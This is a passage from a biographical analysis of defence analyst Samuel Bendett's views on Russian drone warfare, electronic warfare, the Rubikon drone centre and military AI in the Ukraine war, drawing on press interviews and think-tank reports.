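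He was also surprised that Russia carried out so few drone strikes, and told Schmitt and Philipps for *Over Ukraine, Lumbering Turkish-Made Drones Are an Ominous Sign for Russia* (2022) that the assumption it would use its many drones for strikes had been "completely undone". His own research made this less surprising. In 2021 he had written that Russia badly lacked long-range strike drones in Syria and had acquired its first official combat model, the Orion, only in late 2020. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russian Military Drones* (2023) describes the Orion and another combat drone, the Altius, as still in research and development at the start of 2022. By either account, Russia had very few combat drones to use.

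Bendett made a similar mistake about AI. Shortly before the war or just as it began, he said that Russia would definitely use AI in Ukraine to help analyse battlefield data, according to Fortune (2022). In April, in *Russia’s Artificial Intelligence Boom May Not Survive the War* (2022), he reported "no overt evidence" of AI in Russian command or decision-making, apart from one faked video meant to discredit Ukraine's government. He allowed that Russia might be using AI out of public view, but wrote that a gap was becoming clear between the high-tech warfare the Russian military aspired to and the war it was fighting.

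In the same article he predicted that sanctions and emigration could hold back Russian AI for years. Fortune (2022) later reported a Russian industry group's March estimate that 50,000 to 70,000 IT workers had already left. Foreign universities were also ending joint research. He was less certain about military AI. Much of that work was secret and had little connection with private companies, so sanctions might affect it differently. He did not expect research to stop.

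Later reports broadly support him on the civilian side. The Moscow Times wrote in 2025 that most of the progress Russia had made since its 2019 strategy "evaporated" after the invasion, when the chipmaker NVIDIA stopped selling there and skilled workers left. But government activity continued. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), a follow-up to the team's report, described a new Defence Ministry department for AI and a National AI Center the government launched in September 2022 to carry out the strategy.

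## The drone war in Ukraine and his work with the press

By mid-2022 the war in Ukraine was clearly going to be long and mostly static. Russia now needed cheap drones in huge numbers more than the costly prototypes Bendett had followed before the invasion. He gave his fullest account of this change in a CSIS talk on 28 May 2025, *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*. He argued that drones had made gathering troops so dangerous that neither army could easily break through. He was more cautious about AI, which he thought was helping drone operators but not yet replacing them.

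### Cheap drones and volunteers

Russia invaded with about 2,000 drones, according to the official figure Bendett cites. By May 2025, he said, the two armies were using hundreds of thousands a month. His yearly totals vary. At CSIS he estimated that Ukraine had used about 1.5 million drones in 2024 and Russia up to 4 million. In another interview that month, for the Center for the National Interest's *The Drone War Over Ukraine*, he put each side's total at 1.4 to 1.6 million. He did not explain the difference. Both estimates support his main point that armies now use up drones much as they do artillery shells.

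Many of these drones began as civilian products. Soldiers on both sides bought small Chinese DJI Mavic quadcopters for reconnaissance and attacks. In 2025 Russian soldiers were still raising money to buy them, because Russian companies had not produced a good replacement at a similar price.

Both armies also came to rely on first-person-view (FPV) drones, whose pilots wear goggles showing the view from the drone's camera. An FPV drone typically costs between $200 and $1,000, according to Kateryna Bondar, who covered the Ukrainian side at the CSIS event. Late in 2025 Bendett told Jacobsen, in *How Ukraine Became the World’s Most Recorded War*, that before 2022 people barely discussed FPV drones and the drones played no part in battlefield planning.

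Bendett thinks cheap drones favour the defender. They partly made up for Ukraine's shortage of artillery shells, although a shell is more destructive. Both armies acknowledged that one well-trained drone crew could hold off an advancing platoon or even a company. An attacker who gathers enough troops for a breakthrough also gives the enemy's drones an easy target.

In Russia, volunteers and start-ups supplied much of what the army lacked. Russians call them the "People's VPK"; VPK is the Russian abbreviation for the military-industrial complex. Bendett described them as the first semblance of a private arms industry in Russia's history. Before the war he had treated central organisation as one of Russia's main strengths in robotics, but much of the wartime improvement came from outside the ministry and the large arms companies. The time needed to develop and test a new system fell from years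 to weeks or months.

Ground robots changed in the same way. Most of those in use by 2025 were small machines that carried supplies, laid or cleared mines, or blew themselves up at a target. Few fought as the Uran-9's designers had intended. That spring, Russia's defence minister said the best ground robots he had seen were ones soldiers had built at the front.

### Jamming, cables and decoys

In 2017 Bendett named electronic warfare as the one field in which Russia already led, but his later assessment is more mixed. Russia's large jamming vehicles gave off strong signals that helped Ukrainian drones find them, so Russian troops turned to small devices they could carry or install in a trench. Ukrainians admitted that Russian jamming caused them serious trouble. Russians complained that their devices came from too many makers, varied in quality and did not work well together. Both armies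 also shot down their own drones because their units had not told each other what they were flying.

Some drones avoid jamming by using a fibre-optic cable instead of radio, which unwinds behind the drone as it flies. Russian forces in the Kursk region became the first to use large numbers of them in August 2024. Bendett gives these drones much of the credit for pushing Ukrainian troops out of most of the region. Ukraine soon built its own fibre-optic drones.

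He uses such cases to argue that a technical advantage in this war lasts between three weeks and three months before the other side copies or counters it. He gives no data for this rule of thumb, which describes how long one side has a weapon to itself rather than how long the weapon remains useful. More than a year after Kursk, he said both armies' fibre-optic drones were striking far behind the front.

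For long-range attacks, Russia relies on the Shahed, an Iranian drone it began receiving in 2022 and now makes under the name Geran. Bendett put its price at $20,000 to $70,000 and the range of some versions at more than 1,500 kilometres. By May 2025 Russia could launch several hundred in one attack, together with missiles. It also sent cheaper companion drones with little or no explosive, such as the Gerbera, to overwhelm the defenders, who may waste time and ammunition on them. CNAS lists an article by Bendett, *The Phony War*, about Russia's and Ukraine's use of such decoys.

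### Rubikon

The Russian state gradually took control of what the volunteers had started. On 2 August 2024 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov established Rubikon, a centre that develops drones, trains crews and sends its own units into combat, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026). Its members earn far more than ordinary soldiers, and manufacturers supply them directly and get their feedback. Rubikon's units mainly hunt Ukrainian drone crews and attack supply routes well behind the front.

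In the Kyiv Independent's late 2025 article *Deadly, elite, and scaling*, Bendett said that most of the volunteer groups were connected to the Defence Ministry and that the government was moving to "coordinate and co-opt" some of their work. He called the spread of professional drone units through the Russian military "very dangerous". In May he had expected Russia to launch a separate drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in about September or October. It emerged towards the end of the year.

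The Foreign Policy Research Institute's June 2026 study partly supports his warning. It credits Rubikon with a key role in retaking Kursk. Ukrainian brigades near Kostyantynivka also attributed some Russian advances to Rubikon, because they could not hold positions they could no longer supply. But the institute found that Rubikon had not enabled a breakthrough, even where Russia concentrated several of its detachments.

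The study also describes the drawbacks of rapid growth. Rubikon lowered its standards to expand from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 in spring 2026. It also took drone crews from regular units, which probably weakened those units. Rubikon's former commander and about 600 of its personnel moved to another drone formation, the 50th Brigade, and the institute is unsure whether Rubikon will keep its central role.

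Bendett's phrase therefore describes the danger to Ukrainian units facing Rubikon better than it describes the course of the war. The Kyiv Independent, not Bendett, concluded that Ukraine had in effect lost its advantage in drones. By June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* judged that longer-range and more autonomous Ukrainian drones had reversed Russia's recent gains. That reversal is consistent with Bendett's earlier view that advantages are short-lived.

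Russia has nevertheless kept expanding its drone forces. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said Russia's grew from 86,000 people at the start of 2026 to 114,000 by 1 May (*Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says*, Kyiv Independent, 2026). The Foreign Policy Research Institute puts the starting figure at 87,000 and Russia's target at 165,000 by the end of the year, but says Russia was missing its monthly recruitment quotas.

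### Whether drones erased the front line

In August 2026 CNAS posted a notice of Bendett's interview with the Drone Wars Podcast. Its title credits him with the claim that Ukraine's drone war "erased the front line", but the notice does not give his reasons.

In May 2025 Bendett described a "kill box" that extended 10 to 15 kilometres from the line of contact and up to about 3,000 feet into the air. Anyone moving inside it could expect several drones to find and attack them. Rubikon's crews concentrate on targets more than six miles behind the foremost Ukrainian troops, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Russia’s Rubicon Drone Units Reveal About the Future of Massed Effects*. Supply drivers and drone pilots who would once have been fairly safe are now among the main targets.

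The claim is persuasive if "front line" means the edge of the dangerous area, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the armies no longer hold separate territory. In late 2025, Bendett described the fighting along much of the front as essentially positional, with both sides looking for small advances.

### AI and human control

CNAS published Bendett's longest wartime work on AI, *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West*, in May 2024. He wrote that Russian military thinkers believed machines would eventually replace people in military operations but wanted people to remain "firmly in the loop" for the near future. They hoped to use AI mainly to improve drones and to sort information for commanders. He found it difficult to tell whether Russia was using AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine.

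He expected Russia to stay behind the United States and China in AI in the near to medium term. This did not entirely reassure him, because a government that feels it is falling behind may take greater risks to catch up. He also thought Russia was likely to use AI in the command and control of its nuclear forces. That is the most serious possibility in the report, though he did not say that such a system existed.

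A year later he could describe one use of AI in combat more precisely. An operator flies the drone, finds a target and approves it. Software then tracks the target through the drone's camera and steers the last part of the flight. Jamming does not work at that stage because the drone no longer needs the operator's signal. Bendett stressed that these were not autonomous drones. He added that Russians often say "swarm" when they mean a group of drones, almost always with at least one operator per drone.

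He and David Kirichenko, a fellow at the Henry Jackson Society in London, reached a similar conclusion in the Lieber Institute's *The Continuing Autonomous Arms Race* (2025). They wrote that the Russian military kept a person in the loop for the final decision to kill, "at least for now", while Russian companies regularly promised drones that would depend less on people. But if a drone loses contact after the operator approves a target, the operator presumably cannot call off the attack when a civilian appears.

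Both armies have a strong reason to automate at least this last stage. Bendett and Kirichenko cited estimates that AI raised the success rate of Ukrainian FPV strikes from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent. They thought a complete ban on autonomous weapons was unlikely because neither Russia nor China would stop developing them and many of the parts are ordinary commercial products. As the next best option, they proposed that states set their own limits, guided by international law.

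This proposal does not resolve a problem they raise in the same article. They ask what would happen if Ukraine trained its drones to respect the law and Russian soldiers then dressed as civilians to avoid them. Voluntary limits put the side that obeys them at a disadvantage, and that side may abandon the limits when it is losing.

The two also wrote that Ukraine should unveil "real" AI-powered swarms in 2025. Late that year, Bendett told Jacobsen that nobody had yet seen fully autonomous swarms and that people still controlled most drones on both sides. Ukrainian operators worried that AI-enabled drones did not always adapt to small, rapid changes on the battlefield.

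Newer claims suggest that this is changing. In July 2026, *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (Tucker, 2026) said that Ukraine was combining air and ground drones, autonomy and swarming to recapture territory. That September, an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* ("Russia has long used such technologies"; Скубей, 2026), cited Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, as saying that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in AI for drones and already had autonomous models, including the V2U. RT has an obvious interest in repeating this, but an admission from the Ukrainian side deserves some weight. If Beskrestnov is right, Bendett's 2025 description no longer covers every Russian drone. Bendett had mentioned the V2U to Jacobsen, but noted that Russia did not acknowledge it and that most of the information about it came from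 Ukraine.

Bendett expects AI and autonomy to be at the top of the Russian military's agenda after this war. He thinks Russia will continue its infantry assaults as long as it has enough soldiers, and will probably turn to more advanced technology if it runs short of them. He declined to predict what that would look like because, he said, nobody before 2022 had anticipated the present kind of war.

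CNAS also credits him and Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, with a contribution called *Human, Machine, War*. Its subtitle, *How the Mind-Tech Nexus Will Win Future Wars*, suggests a similar interest in combining people with machines.

In his interviews and his article with Kirichenko, Bendett discusses the military risks of AI. A machine might mistake a civilian for a soldier, hackers might turn it against its owners, and it might be unclear who is responsible for a wrongful strike. He does not discuss whether highly capable AI could threaten humanity more generally. When Jacobsen asked whether armies could expand their battlefield data with artificial examples, Bendett said someone who works directly with AI would be a better person to ask.

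### Articles, interviews and quotations

The older version of Bendett's CNA page lists 226 pieces from January 2017 to January 2020. He wrote or co-wrote 48 of them, and the other 178 quote, cite or feature him.

| Outlet | Written by him | Quoting, citing or featuring him | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Defense One | 18 | 34 | 52 |
| The National Interest | 11 | 39 | 50 |
| C4ISRNET | 0 | 42 | 42 |
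| Defense & Aerospace Report | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Breaking Defense | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| War Is Boring | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| All others | 14 | 40 | 54 |
| Total | 48 | 178 | 226 |

Almost two-thirds of the entries come from Defense One, The National Interest and C4ISRNET, which all cover defence for a fairly specialised audience. The year with the most entries was 2018, with 93. The total slightly overstates his output, because CNA lists two articles and one broadcast twice. The National Interest also used the same remark about the Okhotnik, a heavy Russian drone, in May and August 2019.

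Reporters in those years usually asked him to explain a new Russian machine or announcement. C4ISRNET, for example, asked him about a drone shaped like an owl, another that fired a shotgun, and a robot snake. He would explain how the military might use the machine, whether similar ones existed, and sometimes what testing remained.

Defense One interviewed him about changing drone tactics for *Why Ukraine’s drone war is more complex than you think* (2023) and *How drone warfare is changing* (2025). The Modern War Institute at West Point recorded a podcast with him about his 2024 report. Fox News also used the report, and he told the broadcaster that Russia had made some of its statements about military AI before it invaded Ukraine, and that the invasion had turned out to depend heavily on manpower.

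In February 2026 Bendett appeared on the Revolution in Military Affairs podcast, according to CNAS's *Samuel Bendett on Drones and the Future of War* (2026). In August he discussed the drone industry on the BBC's World Business Report, according to CNAS's *The Economic Cost of Russia’s War in Ukraine* (2026).

### Russian sources and combatants' claims

Bendett is useful to reporters largely because he reads what Russians write for one another. He based the 2024 report mainly on Russian-language media and on articles by serving and retired officers, scientists and researchers. He often quickly shares such material on social media. In November 2025, he posted on Bluesky a translation of a claim by the Telegram channel Rybar that Venezuela could use FPV drones with a 40-kilometre range to prevent an American landing. He identified Rybar as pro-Kremlin and linked to the original, but did not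 say whether the claim was realistic.

He has apparently done the same on X with Rubikon's statistics. According to Robotics Press' *Russia's Rubicon Center Is Publishing Drone Kill Statistics* (2026), a secondary source of uncertain reliability, he posted figures in which 12 models made up 75 per cent of the Ukrainian fixed-wing drones Rubikon had intercepted. Even if correct, the figures do not show how many drones Rubikon missed.

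The Kyiv Independent counted 31 strikes in Rubikon's published videos in January 2025, 1,016 in June and 2,246 in November. The newspaper could not verify each strike and warned that armies exaggerate their successes. The increase may also reflect more crews or a decision to publish more footage. A video that ends at impact may not show how much damage the drone did.

LostArmour is a pro-Russian project that tracks destroyed weapons. The Kyiv Independent notes that a New York Times analysis found 97 per cent of its entries accurate, but LostArmour does not publish Russia's losses, so a reader could still get a one-sided view of the war.

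Bendett warned the Center for the National Interest that public material shows only a fraction of the fighting and that each side prefers to show its successes. He compares social media with official statements and other reporting. The most convincing evidence he cites comes from unflattering admissions by either side. At CSIS, for instance, he noted that Russians acknowledged Ukraine's lead in sea drones, which had badly damaged Russia's Black Sea Fleet, and were copying some Ukrainian designs.

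Bendett has far less information about Russian military AI. He told Jacobsen that he had heard nothing more about a military AI centre the Defence Ministry announced in 2022. Three-quarters of a Russian article on the subject may now be a summary of Western programmes. He therefore assumes that Russia is pursuing the same uses of AI as Ukraine, which is consistent with what Russian officials said before the war. This is a reasonable guess about Russia's aims but weak evidence of what its forces can do.
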